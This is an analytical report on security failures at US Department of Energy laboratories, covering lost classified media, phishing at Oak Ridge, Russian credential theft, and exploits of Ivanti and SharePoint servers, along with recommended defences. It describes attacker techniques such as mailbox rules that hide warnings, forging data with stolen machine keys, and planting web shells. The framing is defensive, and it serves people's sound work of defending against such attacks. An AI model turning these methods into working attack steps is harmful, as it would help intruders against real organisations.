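In July 2004, Nanos did not know that the missing disks had never existed. They could have held weapons data, and the laboratory had just had several similar losses. Officials told GAO that Los Alamos already had enough rules and that employees knew them. The problem was a long-standing attitude that precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. If Nanos believed this, he had some reason to think that another memo would achieve nothing. The reviews found 430 safety and security problems that had to be fixed before work could restart and 3,047 that could wait. Laboratory staff destroyed about 15,000 more pieces of media and moved the remaining 20,000 into central libraries. NNSA's local manager and the Republican chairmen overseeing the matter in Congress thought the decision to stop work was right, although the chairmen objected to taxpayers paying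 for it (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*).

There is less evidence that the stand-down changed behaviour. GAO counted at least three serious safety incidents after it began in which employees had not followed procedures. In one, an employee inhaled acid fumes, went to hospital and did not tell managers for seven weeks. The stand-down also did little to discipline the contractor financially. NNSA agreed to reimburse all but $14.3 million of the cost, and that amount was still in dispute in late 2005. Even by the laboratory's low estimate, the stand-down cost about 20 times as much as the fee cut.

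The best argument against the Los Alamos stand-down is that the laboratory could have stopped less work. DOE's other sites halted only their work with accountable media. Almost all of them restarted within six weeks, and together they reported costs of $13.2 million. The comparison is rough, since GAO could not verify the costs and some offices did not count staff time. But Los Alamos had also destroyed about 45,000 items before the stand-down without closing the laboratory, three times as many as during the stand-down.

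Stopping work with classified media was reasonable while two disks seemed to be missing, but stopping everything else is much harder to justify as a way to protect secrets, because most of the affected work didn't involve classified media. The safety record is a better justification, though the local NNSA manager had earlier discussed a series of limited stoppages at individual facilities. Baker and Hamilton's warning about fear also applies. The employees who falsified the inventory were hiding a clerical error, and a ten-month shutdown was unlikely to make employees more willing to admit such errors.

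### The archivist's memory stick

On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos went to a trailer after neighbours reported a fight. They found a memory stick with what appeared to be images of classified documents, along with several hundred pages with classified markings, according to DOE's Inspector General, Gregory Friedman. The trailer belonged to a 22-year-old archivist who had converted documents to electronic form for a laboratory subcontractor.

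Accounts differ on how much material was involved. The Los Angeles Times' *Breach at lab called significant* cites a summary that listed 408 classified documents on more than one memory stick, a figure the newspaper could not confirm. The archivist's lawyer described a single storage device and about 200 pages. The documents came from a vault in the division that tests weapon components, and some contained nuclear weapons data, according to an insider's briefing in POGO's *From One Lab to Another*.

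The Washington Times (2006) reported that Los Alamos had already banned memory sticks, but the ban did not prevent this incident. The 2004 improvements did not help much either, because counting disks every week shows whether a listed disk is missing, but a private memory stick isn't on the list, and copying files onto it leaves the originals in place. Lee's tapes had escaped notice in the same way. Nearly a year after DOE's July 2007 order to the contractor, GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) still called for long-term strategies to improve security there.

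### Which controls would have helped

Destroying media leaves fewer items to track, which mainly addresses the kind of losses that occurred from 2002 to 2004. When 80,000 items were counted only once a year, one could be missing for months before anyone noticed. In 2005, Los Alamos expected an expanded classified network to let it reduce the number of items to fewer than 5,000.

**Central libraries.** Security specialists in the 20 libraries counted the contents every day until February 2005, when NNSA relaxed the rule to once a week. In 2000, a library like this would have narrowed the period in which the hard drives could have disappeared from five months to a few days, and a sign-out record would have shown who had them. Libraries can also prevent a repeat of the 2004 error if the librarian must have a disk in hand before entering its bar code.

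A diskless workstation has no storage of its own. It loads its operating system and files over the classified network from a server in a locked room, so the user has no drive to lose or keep in a desk. Diskless workstations would have removed much of the reason for having tens of thousands of items of removable media. They don't suit people who work away from the network, such as the emergency team, though Baker and Hamilton suggested that the team could use secure communications instead of carrying drives. They also put more data within reach of whoever administers the server. Diskless machines on the classified side alone would not have stopped Lee, who made his tapes after moving the files to the unclassified side. The restriction on transfers between the two sides addressed that weakness.

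Disabling the ports that accept memory sticks backs up a ban with a physical barrier, which Los Alamos needed in 2006. Technicians can disable the ports in software, or they can lock or fill them. The software method is easier to manage, but anyone with a privileged account may be able to undo it. Neither method would have stopped the archivist from carrying out paper.

Under a two-person rule, nobody may remove or copy classified media alone. Baker and Hamilton included it among the measures they wanted Los Alamos to consider in 2000. It addresses misuse by employees with legitimate access, which none of the other controls solves. With the rule in place, Lee would have needed a cooperative or inattentive colleague on each of about 70 days. The rule takes up two people's time and works only if the second person pays attention, so it makes most sense for vaults and for the few machines that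 can still write to removable media.

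## Keeping phishing emails from giving intruders a way in

Locked vaults and disk inventories help against laboratory insiders. Outsiders have to get in first, and a deceptive email is an easy way to do it. Phishing let intruders into Oak Ridge in 2007 and 2011, and in 2022 a Russian group used it to try to steal nuclear scientists' passwords. The 2007 emails planted a program on employees' computers, while the 2022 emails led to fake login pages, so a defence that works well against one method may do little against the other.

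### The 2007 attack on Oak Ridge

The first email arrived on October 29, 2007, and at least six more waves followed, according to CBS News' *Phishing At Top Lab Lands A Big One*. The intruders wrote seven different messages, including one advertising a scientific conference and another supposedly about a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. The intruders told recipients to open an attachment for more information or, according to Vaas (2007) in *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs*, to click on a link. The laboratory counted about 1,100 attempts and believed about 11 employees had fallen for them.

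It isn't clear whether the laboratory was counting emails or recipients. CBS News reported 1,100 messages, but Markoff (2007) wrote in *China Link Suspected in Lab Hacking* that the emails went to roughly 1,100 employees, about a quarter of the staff. If the figure refers to employees, the number of messages could have been several times higher.

Opening the attachment planted a program on the employee's computer. Markoff obtained a confidential government warning about programs of this kind that copy data such as passwords and send it to a remote address. Oak Ridge declined to explain how the intruders got from office computers to a database, but a stolen password would have been the simplest way.

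The database held the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of people who visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004. Oak Ridge's director, Thom Mason, told employees about the attack on December 3, five weeks after the first email. By the time the news became public three days later, the laboratory had sent about 12,000 letters to people whose data might be at risk. In his memo, quoted in *Cyber hackers hit ORNL; thousands potentially affected* (Munger, 2007), Mason wrote that every security system had been in place and in compliance.

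A spokesman, Billy Stair, told CBS News that the intruders had "no access at all" to Jaguar, Oak Ridge's supercomputer and then the second fastest in the world. But investigators were still reconstructing the attack when he said this, and Mason expected that work to take weeks or longer.

In December, Oak Ridge said it had reason to believe that the intruders had stolen data from the database. When Munger asked in January whether the laboratory was sure, Stair said only that the intruders had tried (Munger (2008), in *Follow-up*). Nobody had reported any misuse of the data by then.

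### Why anyone would want a list of visitors

Mark Rasch, a former head of computer crime at the Justice Department, suggested in *U.S. labs under cyberattack* (Waterman, 2007) that the intruders might have taken the list simply because they could get it. But he added that a foreign intelligence service could use the list for leads on who might have access to classified information.

Oak Ridge had about 3,000 guest researchers a year. Published papers show what many scientists work on, but not who has visited a particular laboratory. An intelligence service with a list of these visitors could pick out those in a field of interest and approach them at conferences, or check which of its own country's scientists had been there. Birth dates and Social Security numbers would help the service tell apart people with the same name and match them to records stolen elsewhere.

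The list would also help intruders phish more people. Someone who attended a workshop at Oak Ridge in 2003 would probably open an email about a follow-up workshop. But much of the list would be of little use, because it also covered businesspeople and journalists.

### Other laboratories and the link to China

Mason described the attack as part of a coordinated attempt on many laboratories and other institutions. Los Alamos said intruders had got into fewer than ten of its unclassified computers, but its spokesman told ABC News that they had removed "a significant amount of data" (*Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs*, 2007). Livermore received about 1,000 emails with attachments in October and November and said its defences had stopped the attack. Pacific Northwest isolated one desktop computer that intruders might have reached, but did not know whether the case was related.

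The public evidence linking the attacks to China was suggestive but limited. Researchers traced some of the internet addresses in the government warning to China, but noted that intruders often hijack computers there to hide their own location. FBI and Homeland Security officials told ABC News they believed the attacks came from China, but investigators could not tell whether a government or a private group was responsible. A Homeland Security official told Waterman that the attacks in the warning were similar but not necessarily connected. Oak Ridge would not confirm the reports about China, though Stair said the laboratory could "speculate with some confidence" about who the intruders were.

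### What training can achieve

Mason's memo told employees not to open attachments or links unless they were absolutely sure who had sent them. This is sensible advice, but simple arithmetic shows why it can't be the main defence.

Suppose the intruders sent 1,100 messages and each had a 1 percent chance of being opened, independently of the others. The expected number of openings is 11, the number Oak Ridge reported. The chance that nobody opens any of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,100 times, or about 1 in 63,000. The chance of at least one opening is therefore above 99.99 percent. Better training would lower the 1 percent, with these results:

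| Chance that each message is opened | Expected openings | Chance of at least one opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 99.998% |
| 0.5% | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.11 | 10% |

Even if training made employees ten times as careful, which would be a remarkable success, intruders would still get in two times out of three, and they could try again the next month.

The independence assumption isn't quite right, because how convincing a message is affects everyone who receives it. In the most extreme case, everyone who got the same version would react the same way, so the intruders would have only seven chances, and at 1 percent each the total would be about 7 percent. But then Oak Ridge would have seen either no openings or a great many, and it saw 11. The real chance was probably much closer to the figure in the table. Bruce Brody, a former head of cybersecurity at DOE, similarly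 told Waterman that it is almost impossible to protect every user from even slightly sophisticated phishing.

Training is still worth doing because the laboratory has fewer computers to clean up when fewer employees open phishing emails. An employee who reports a suspicious email also gives the security team a chance to delete the other copies and block the next wave. At Oak Ridge, a quick report of the first message could have helped with the six waves that followed. A laboratory should therefore judge its training by how fast employees report a phishing email as well as by how many click on it.

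### The fake login pages of 2022

Reuters (2023) reported that in August and September 2022 a Russian hacking group known as Cold River made fake login pages for Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore and emailed nuclear scientists to get them to enter their passwords. Reuters relied on internet records, and five outside experts confirmed that the digital traces matched the group's earlier work. Reuters could not determine why the group chose these laboratories or whether it got into any of them. Brookhaven and DOE declined to comment, and Livermore did not respond.

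Reuters also traced email accounts from the group's earlier operations to Andrey Korinets, an IT worker in Syktyvkar, Russia. Korinets said the accounts were his but that he knew nothing about Cold River.

In December 2023, US prosecutors charged Korinets and Ruslan Peretyatko, an officer in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), with conspiracy. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2023) identifies the group as a unit of the FSB and alleges that it did get into an account at a DOE facility:

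1. On May 30, 2022, the group created an email account in the name of a real State Department employee and used it to send a link to a nuclear engineer at the facility.
2. Days later, the engineer clicked on the link and entered a work email password.
3. The group logged in to the engineer's email and added a rule that sent any message from the IT department straight to the deleted items folder, so the engineer would not see warnings about the logins.
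4. In August, it wrote to the engineer's colleagues from new accounts, including one that imitated the engineer's personal address.

The group also wrote to employees at several other DOE facilities that summer. Some of its emails mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. When one employee wrote back to ask for it, the group sent a PDF with a link to a page for collecting passwords. Mason's advice from 2007 would not have helped much, because the employee had asked for the file and probably felt sure who was sending it.

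The indictment does not name the engineer's facility, so it doesn't show that the group got into Brookhaven, Argonne or Livermore. Another target worked in the federal court district of Northern California, which includes the Berkeley and SLAC laboratories as well as Livermore. The indictment alleges a break-in to an email account and describes no access to research systems. The break-in remains an allegation, as the Justice Department's *Two Russian Nationals Working with Russia’s Federal Security Service Charged* states.

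In October 2024, the Justice Department announced the seizure of 41 domains that the group had used, while Microsoft went to court to seize another 66. The affidavit supporting the Justice Department's seizure listed DOE staff among the targets. Seizing a domain breaks the links to it in emails already sent, but the group can register a new one cheaply. According to the Treasury Department's *United States and the United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russian State Intelligence-Sponsored* (2023), Korinets alone had created at least 39.

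### Matching the defence to the attack

The 2007 attackers needed their program to run on a laboratory computer, while the 2022 group needed only a password, which it could use from anywhere. Antivirus software on the engineer's computer might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Attachment filtering works best against emails that carry malware in an attached file. Before delivering a message, the mail system blocks risky file types and scans attachments for known malware. Some systems also open each file on an isolated test machine to see what it does. Livermore's experience in 2007 suggests that defences of the time could stop such a campaign, although the emails sent to Livermore may have differed from those sent to Oak Ridge. Filtering is much weaker against a PDF that contains only an ordinary-looking link, and it has nothing to inspect when the attacker deliberately leaves out the attachment.

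Isolated browsing opens an employee's web pages on a disposable remote machine, which sends only an image of the page to the employee's screen. Any malicious code on a page runs on the remote machine instead of the employee's. An employee can still type a password into a fake page, though, unless the system also blocks typing on unfamiliar sites.

Phishing-resistant login is the best defence against fake login pages. Ordinary two-factor login, which uses a password and a one-time code, isn't enough because a fake page can collect both and pass them to the real site before the code expires. The Treasury Department said that Peretyatko and other FSB officers had researched malware for evading two-factor login.

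A passkey, a common form of phishing-resistant login, replaces the code with a pair of cryptographic keys. The employee's phone, computer or security key holds the private key, and the real site holds the matching public key. At each login, the site sends a random number. The browser adds the site's address, the device signs the result with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. On a fake page, the address is wrong, so the device has no matching key to use even if the employee is fooled, and there is no code to give away.

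Passkeys would have made stolen passwords much less useful, but they would not have stopped the 2007 emails from installing a program on employees' computers. Such a program can wait until an employee logs in and then use the open session. Laboratories therefore need filtering or isolation as well as passkeys.

### What DOE requires and what sites have done

An order from the Department of Energy (2024) requires phishing-resistant login on all networks, applications and systems. The department's systems must stop accepting text-message codes, other one-time codes and prompts that a user approves on a phone. The order also requires phishing exercises at least once a quarter, and federal computers must run antivirus software that checks suspicious files against constantly updated information about malware.

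The requirements are less direct for contractor-run laboratories. Contractors' employees must use phishing-resistant login for accounts that DOE hosts. But the order's separate list of contractor requirements doesn't include it, and instead requires contractors to follow the security plans applied through their contracts. Whether a laboratory must use phishing-resistant login for its other accounts therefore depends largely on its plan and contract.

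The best public figures on adoption of phishing-resistant login come from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), which covers fiscal 2024. Auditors rated six unnamed sites on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or above counts as effective. Four sites were effective for ordinary users, and five for users with privileged accounts. The remaining site scored 3 for ordinary accounts but only 2 for privileged ones, which need stronger protection. Six sites are too few to judge the whole department, and some of them may not be laboratories.

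Five of the six sites had run phishing exercises. Training for administrators was less reliable. At one site, auditors checked 25 privileged users and found that 13 had not completed their specialised training in the past year. The security team there had no authority to disable their accounts.

Two-factor login does not always meet the 2024 standard. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *DUO Two-factor Authentication* describes the use of Duo. Duo supports phishing-resistant methods, but it also supports phone prompts, which the order rules out for DOE systems. Its protection against fake login pages at Brookhaven depends on which methods the laboratory allows.

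Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an open-science laboratory in California, opened a trial of passkeys to volunteers in December 2025, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). After three months, it scheduled the switch to passkeys for all operations staff in April and for the research divisions in May. Federal smart cards can also resist phishing, but Berkeley Lab doesn't require them for its own systems. The cards can be a poor fit for a varied workforce. The Agriculture Department, for example, has seasonal workers who can't get the cards and laboratory staff whose cards wouldn't survive decontamination, according to CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*.

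Some of Berkeley Lab's older tools don't work with passkeys, so the lab announced a "Passkey Holiday", which lets employees switch back to one-time codes for a while. During that time, a fake login page could again capture a working code.

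## Securing internet-facing servers and vendor software

A passkey protects an employee's login, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in a server may not need to log in. Most of the publicly known breaches at DOE sites since 2020 began in a server or a supplier's product rather than with an email to an employee. Earlier intruders used the same method, getting into Pacific Northwest through a public web server in 2011 and taking DOE personnel data through an outdated web application in 2013. Intruders can now search for vulnerable servers on an enormous scale, and some of the products they exploit are ones that organisations buy to protect their networks.

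### Why intruders target servers

An exploit for a server works on nearly every unpatched copy of the product without anyone clicking on anything, unlike a phishing email, which has to fool somebody and which any recipient can report.

QTFY, a hacking group that works for a private company in Nanjing, routinely searches for such servers. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, describes the group's scanning system, QScan. Central servers assigned tasks to a pool of rented machines, mostly outside China, and collected the results. The system held over 200 exploits and processed more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024.

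The group also kept the results of nearly ten years of scanning. In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) notes that it could use this database to find targets quickly whenever a new flaw became known. A laboratory that does not already know whether it owns the affected product is at a disadvantage. Uren adds that QTFY's customers include China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military.

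Edge devices are products such as firewalls and remote-access gateways that sit where an organisation's network meets the internet. They are especially attractive targets because they have to accept connections from outside, and many can't run the security software that staff install on ordinary computers, which makes intruders hard to spot. *Attackers exploited Citrix NetScaler zero-day for at least three weeks undetected* (Kapko, September 2026) reported that intruders, some suspected of working for governments, had used a flaw in one such product against dozens of organisations.

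Vendors sometimes know about part of a flaw before their customers do. The software company Ivanti found part of a flaw during internal checks in June 2026 but decided that it did not justify an early fix, according to *Ivanti misses opportunity to fix vulnerability before attackers got to work* (Kapko, 2026). Attackers were exploiting the flaw by October.

### SolarWinds and the tampered update

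Network-management software monitors an organisation's routers and servers, so it needs to connect to most of them and often stores their passwords. In 2020, intruders tampered with an update to SolarWinds' management software before the company released it, so customers installed the malicious code themselves.

DOE and NNSA were among the victims, according to Quartz's *A Microsoft software flaw gave hackers access*. Gizchina's *US nuclear agency hit in Microsoft server vulnerability hack* reports that DOE said at the time that the breach affected only its business systems. That may well be right, but management software can usually reach far beyond the server it runs on, so finding the malware only on business systems doesn't show where the intruders could have gone next.

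The SolarWinds attackers got in through a software update, so fast patching would have made things worse. Waiting a week or two for other customers to find problems, as some organisations do with routine updates, would not have helped much either, because the hidden code went unnoticed for months. Restricting the management server's connections to the internet is a better defence. Hidden code of this kind has to fetch instructions from its operators there, and a management server has little reason to contact anyone online except its vendor.

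### MOVEit, Idaho and data kept on other people's platforms

The two breaches of 2023 were thefts of personal data, and neither required the intruders to get into a laboratory's research network.

Intruders used a zero-day flaw in MOVEit, a product for sending large or sensitive files, to take data on about 100,000 people from two DOE sites. The sites, neither of them a national laboratory, were Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a consortium of universities that works for DOE, and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which buries radioactive waste from the weapons programme. A transfer server only has to keep a file until the recipient has collected it, so files can be deleted automatically after a few days. This limits what an intruder can take, whatever flaw they use.

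In November 2023, intruders stole data on current and former employees of Idaho National Laboratory from a human-resources system that ran outside the laboratory. The laboratory's firewalls and network segmentation could not protect data stored there.

### Ivanti flaws at three laboratories

Ivanti's Cloud Services Appliance lets an organisation manage its employees' computers over the internet. In August 2026, the FBI, NSA and CNMF disclosed that QTFY had exploited zero-days in this product at three DOE laboratories in September 2024. They did not name the laboratories.

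They also did not say what the group took. In their 23-entry timeline, the entry for the three laboratories records only that the group used the exploits there, and mentions neither failure nor theft. Other entries do include outcomes. One records that QTFY scanned DOE for vulnerabilities in May 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to get in. Another, from May 2024, records that the group exfiltrated data from over 300 organisations through a flaw in a different company's gateway.

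An FBI affidavit released the same day appears to go further. According to *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026), the group used the flaws to intrude on the three laboratories' networks, so it probably controlled at least the appliances. It is unknown whether the group went deeper into the networks.

In covering the disclosure, KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* overstated the group's success by counting the Senate among the break-ins. The three agencies recorded only scanning and a failed attempt there.

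Attacks on other organisations through the same flaws suggest what could have happened at the laboratories. CISA and the FBI's *Threat Actors Chained Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Cloud Service Applications* (2025) describes intruders combining several flaws to run commands on the appliance, steal administrators' passwords and plant web shells, which are scripts for controlling a server through its website. At one organisation the intruders moved on to two more servers.

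Three other sites caught the intrusions early. An administrator at the first noticed unauthorized user accounts, security software raised an alert at the second, and the third knew what to look for from clues provided by the other two. All three replaced the appliance with a clean, upgraded copy.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, investigated the same campaign. *Houken* (ANSSI, 2025) reports that in three French cases the intruders moved from the appliance to internal systems. ANSSI attributes the campaign to a group it calls Houken, not to QTFY, but one of the internet addresses it lists is also on the US list of addresses that QTFY controlled. The same people may therefore have carried out the French and US intrusions, or separate groups may have shared some equipment.

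ANSSI also found that the intruders tried to fix the flaws after getting in, probably to keep out rivals. A laboratory that tested its appliance afterwards could have found no flaws and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

Ivanti released its patch on September 10, too late for the first victims: log files recording the theft of passwords are dated from September 4. NCSC Ireland (2024) noted that the patch also closed a second, critical flaw, which Ivanti disclosed only on September 19. For those nine days, customers deciding how urgently to install the patch did not know everything it fixed.

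### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents and running internal websites. The attacks worked only against copies of SharePoint that organisations ran on their own servers, not Microsoft's cloud version.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the earliest known exploitation attempts to July 7. The revision history of Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) gives the dates of the warning and the last fix. The other dates come mostly from DOE's statements to the press.

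| Date in 2025 | Days since first known attempt | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 7 | 0 | Attackers try to exploit two SharePoint flaws |
| July 8 | 1 | Microsoft's July update fixes the flaws only partly |
| July 18 | 11 | The attacks begin to affect DOE, including NNSA |
| July 19 | 12 | Microsoft publishes a warning |
| July 21 | 14 | Microsoft releases the last complete fix, for SharePoint 2016 |
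| July 23 | 16 | DOE says it is restoring the affected systems |
| July 30 | 23 | DOE says Fermilab's servers are back online |

DOE never published a date for containing the intruders. The last two rows give the dates when DOE spoke to reporters, so it may have shut the intruders out days earlier.

The department told Reuters that the attacks had affected "a very small number of systems", The Jerusalem Post reported. It attributed the limited impact to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which the flaws did not affect. According to The CyberWire, an anonymous source told Bloomberg that the intruders had also compromised parts of DOE outside NNSA but were not believed to have reached sensitive or classified information.

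Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, was another target. Bloomberg Law's *Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack* (2025) quotes a DOE spokesperson as saying that attackers "did attempt to access" Fermilab's SharePoint servers, but that defenders identified them quickly and they reached no sensitive or classified data. This leaves open whether the attempt succeeded. The spokesperson also said the servers were "back online", so the attack did cause some disruption. Insurance Journal reported that the campaign breached more than 400 organisations worldwide.

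The Kansas City National Security Campus, a factory rather than a laboratory, makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers breach Kansas City nuclear weapons facility via Microsoft SharePoint flaws*, a summary of reporting by CSO Online, dates the plant's breach to August, but also says that NSA staff were already there helping by early August, which suggests that the intruders may have got in during July. The date matters because the plant could not have installed a complete fix in mid-July, but by August it would have had more than a week to do so.

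### Why faster patching would not have been enough

Even a laboratory that installed every update within an hour would have had only Microsoft's partial fix of July 8 in place when the attacks reached DOE ten days later. If it ran SharePoint 2016, it would have waited another three days for a complete fix.

Microsoft's later updates fixed two new flaws that let attackers get around the July 8 update. *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, describes the new flaws as "not actively exploited", although CISA had added one of them to its list of exploited flaws on July 20. If the attackers at DOE used only the original flaws, the July 8 update might have stopped them, and ten days would have been plenty of time to install it.

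The evidence suggests that the attackers who breached NNSA used a new flaw. Microsoft told customers that a particular malicious file was a sign that one of the new flaws had been exploited, and The CyberWire linked the NNSA breach to the same flaw. DOE itself called it a zero-day. However, nobody has published a technical account of the DOE attacks that would settle the question.

Patching also didn't stop the intruders from using the "machine keys" they had already stolen. A SharePoint server uses these secret keys to check that data coming back from a user's browser is genuine, so anyone who has them can forge data that the server will trust. An update that fixes the original flaw doesn't change the keys. A laboratory that patched perfectly on July 21 could therefore have been breached again by the same intruders the next day.

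Some protection was available before the complete fix. Microsoft said that a scanning feature, set to its strictest mode and combined with antivirus software, would stop attackers who had no login. Microsoft had turned the feature on by default in a September 2023 update, though not necessarily in the strictest mode. A server unreachable from the internet was also much safer. But Microsoft's warning came a day after the attacks reached DOE, so these measures would have helped only a laboratory that already had them in place.

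Patching is still worthwhile. In their timeline of QTFY's activities, the FBI, NSA and CNMF describe only the Ivanti flaws as zero-days. In August 2021, the group was still exploiting a web-publishing software flaw with a catalogue number from 2019. Prompt patching defeats attacks like that one, and it is one of the cheaper measures a laboratory can take.

### Finding exposed servers

The first step is an inventory of everything the laboratory exposes to the internet. Staff can build one by scanning the laboratory's own addresses from outside, as QTFY does, and comparing the results with what each department believes it is running. Each entry needs the software version, the date vendor support ends, and the name of someone authorized to turn the server off. Compiling this inventory is hard at a large laboratory. In 2008, Los Alamos didn't know exactly how many machines it had.

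Support dates matter because vendors eventually stop fixing old products. The Ivanti attacks involved version 4.6 of the appliance, which Ivanti no longer supports. According to Ivanti, nobody had exploited the flaws in version 5.0. If that is right, the three laboratories could probably have avoided the attack by upgrading in time.

An inventory should also cover the information that servers expose. In 2021 the ethical hacking group Sakura Samurai looked for weaknesses at Fermilab with the knowledge of its managers, who could protect critical information beforehand. Physics World's *Ethical hacking group worms its way into Fermilab* reports that the group got in through several unsecured entry points. The group found configuration data for the NOvA neutrino experiment, more than 4,500 "tickets" that staff used to track internal projects, and login details that, according to group member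 Robert Willis, would have let an attacker infect a server.

The hackers mostly used manual methods and basic tools. Willis said the tests took a long time because Fermilab is open by design, and the group had to ask when it wasn't obvious whether the laboratory had meant to publish something. Fermilab's spokesperson said hackers could not have changed experimental results because the laboratory controls access to the data. Willis had an interest in making the findings sound serious, but thousands of project tickets would be useful to an intruder even without a password, because such tickets often include the names of machines, who looks after them and what is wrong with them.

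Fermilab checked and fixed the problems within two weeks of the group first contacting it. The inexpensive test found mistakes that the laboratory's staff had overlooked. The FBI, NSA and CNMF now recommend regular checks for published passwords and similar secrets.

### Taking servers off the internet and isolating the rest

For each server in the inventory, the laboratory should ask whether outsiders need to reach it. A public website and a login machine for visiting scientists have to be reachable from the internet, but a SharePoint site for staff usually doesn't. The laboratory can put that site behind a virtual private network, so that people have to log in to a gateway before they can connect to the server.

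A laboratory is better off with one exposed gateway than with 30 exposed servers, even though attackers often target gateways. QTFY, for example, exploited flaws in virtual private network products from Pulse Secure and Fortinet. But staff can watch one gateway closely and patch it first, and an intruder who gets through it still needs a way into the server behind it.

The remaining edge devices should be in their own part of the network, with firewall rules that allow only the connections each device needs. An appliance that manages laptops, for example, does not need to connect to a supercomputer's storage. Administrators should not reuse a device's passwords elsewhere, and each device should send its logs to a separate machine as it writes them. In one of the Ivanti cases, the intruders removed evidence from the appliance. They couldn't have removed logs already stored out of their reach.

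Isolation does not depend on knowing about the flaw in advance, so it is the best protection against zero-days. It can be inconvenient because each new service needs a new rule, and staff under pressure tend to write broad rules that they never remove.

### Patching in an emergency

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, installing the update is only part of the job. NSA (2026) also recommends looking for signs that the intruders are already inside. For SharePoint, a careful response based on CISA's and Microsoft's advice would go roughly like this:

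1. Disconnect the server from the internet if the scanning feature can't be turned on. If the server has to stay connected, put it behind a gateway that requires a login.
2. Change the machine keys.
3. Install the complete fix.
4. Change the machine keys again.
5. Search the server for web shells and remove any malicious modules from its configuration files by hand.
6. Restart the web server software.

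Staff change the keys before installing the fix to lock out anyone who already has the old ones. They change them again afterward in case someone stole the new keys before the fix was in place. They then remove malicious modules from the configuration files before the restart, because any that remain would load again.

The laboratory also has to be able to do all this at short notice. July 18, 2025 was a Friday, and Microsoft issued its warning on Saturday and the last complete fix on Monday. A laboratory that needed a manager's signature to disconnect a server could easily have left it connected all weekend. Someone on call should have the authority to disconnect servers without prior approval.

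### Limiting what vendors hold

Moving a service to a vendor's cloud can be a good defence, as the SharePoint attacks showed, because the vendor can fix its own servers without waiting for hundreds of customers to install a patch. But it also makes the laboratory depend on security controls it doesn't run and may not be able to inspect, as Idaho's experience shows.

A laboratory controls which data it sends to vendors. A training website needs a name and a work email address, but not a birth date. A payroll system needs Social Security numbers and bank details, but not those of someone who left ten years ago. Laboratories must keep some of these records for legal reasons, but they can move the older ones to storage with no internet connection.

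A laboratory's contract with a software vendor can require the vendor to delete data on a schedule, use phishing-resistant login for its administrators and report a breach within a fixed number of hours. A contract can't prevent a zero-day attack, but deleting old records beforehand reduces the number of people the laboratory has to notify after a breach.

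## Stopping an intruder from moving toward research systems

An exploited server or a successful phishing email usually gives an intruder access to one of a national laboratory's thousands of machines. The intruder's next steps depend on what that machine and its user can reach. The April 2011 breach of Oak Ridge is unusually well documented on this point because an employee at the laboratory's neutron source later published an account of how the malware spread and which parts of the laboratory kept working.

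### The Oak Ridge breach day by day

On Thursday, April 7, about 530 Oak Ridge employees received an email that seemed to come from human resources, with a link to information about their benefits. According to Zetter's *Everyone Has Been Hacked. Now What?*, 57 of them clicked. The link opened a web page that used a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer to install malware silently. Someone had described the flaw on a public mailing list three months earlier, but Microsoft had not yet fixed it.

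The malware infected only two machines. eWeek reported that it was designed to delete itself if it could not take over a computer, which may be why so few of the clicks led to an infection.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 7 | The emails arrive and the malware infects two machines |
| Monday, April 11 | Staff spot suspicious traffic leaving a server and decide to watch it |
| Tuesday, April 12 | Microsoft releases a fix for the browser flaw |
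| Friday, April 15 | With malicious activity on more servers, the laboratory cuts off email and the internet |
| Tuesday, April 19 | Email returns, without attachments |
| Sunday, May 1 | Internet access returns, but some email restrictions last for more than another month |

The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said managers decided to disconnect at around midnight on the Friday (Hale, 2011, *Oak Ridge hit by cyber attack*). The public website stayed up because it was on a different network. eWeek reported that employees who needed the internet had to work elsewhere and that outside contractors lost access to the laboratory's systems. Meanwhile, technicians scanned portable devices such as memory sticks for the malware.

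Sources disagree on several of the numbers. Threatpost reported 573 recipients, and *Perfect storm for ORNL cyber attack* (2011), a news item reposted on a blog, reported 48 clicks. These differences hardly matter, because between 8 and 11 percent of the recipients clicked either way.

Accounts differ much more widely on how much data was stolen. Zetter wrote that only a few megabytes got out. SC Media's *Department of Energy-funded lab silenced by APT attack* reports that Barbara Penland, a laboratory spokeswoman, put the amount at up to one gigabyte, hundreds of times as much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* also lists about one gigabyte. Penland spoke during the clean-up, so her figure may have been an early upper limit, but nobody has published a final count.

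Penland also said that the data was encrypted. This would be reassuring if the laboratory had encrypted it and kept the key. But intruders often encrypt what they steal to hide it from monitoring tools, and the laboratory could not have read data encrypted that way.

### One employee's rights on many machines

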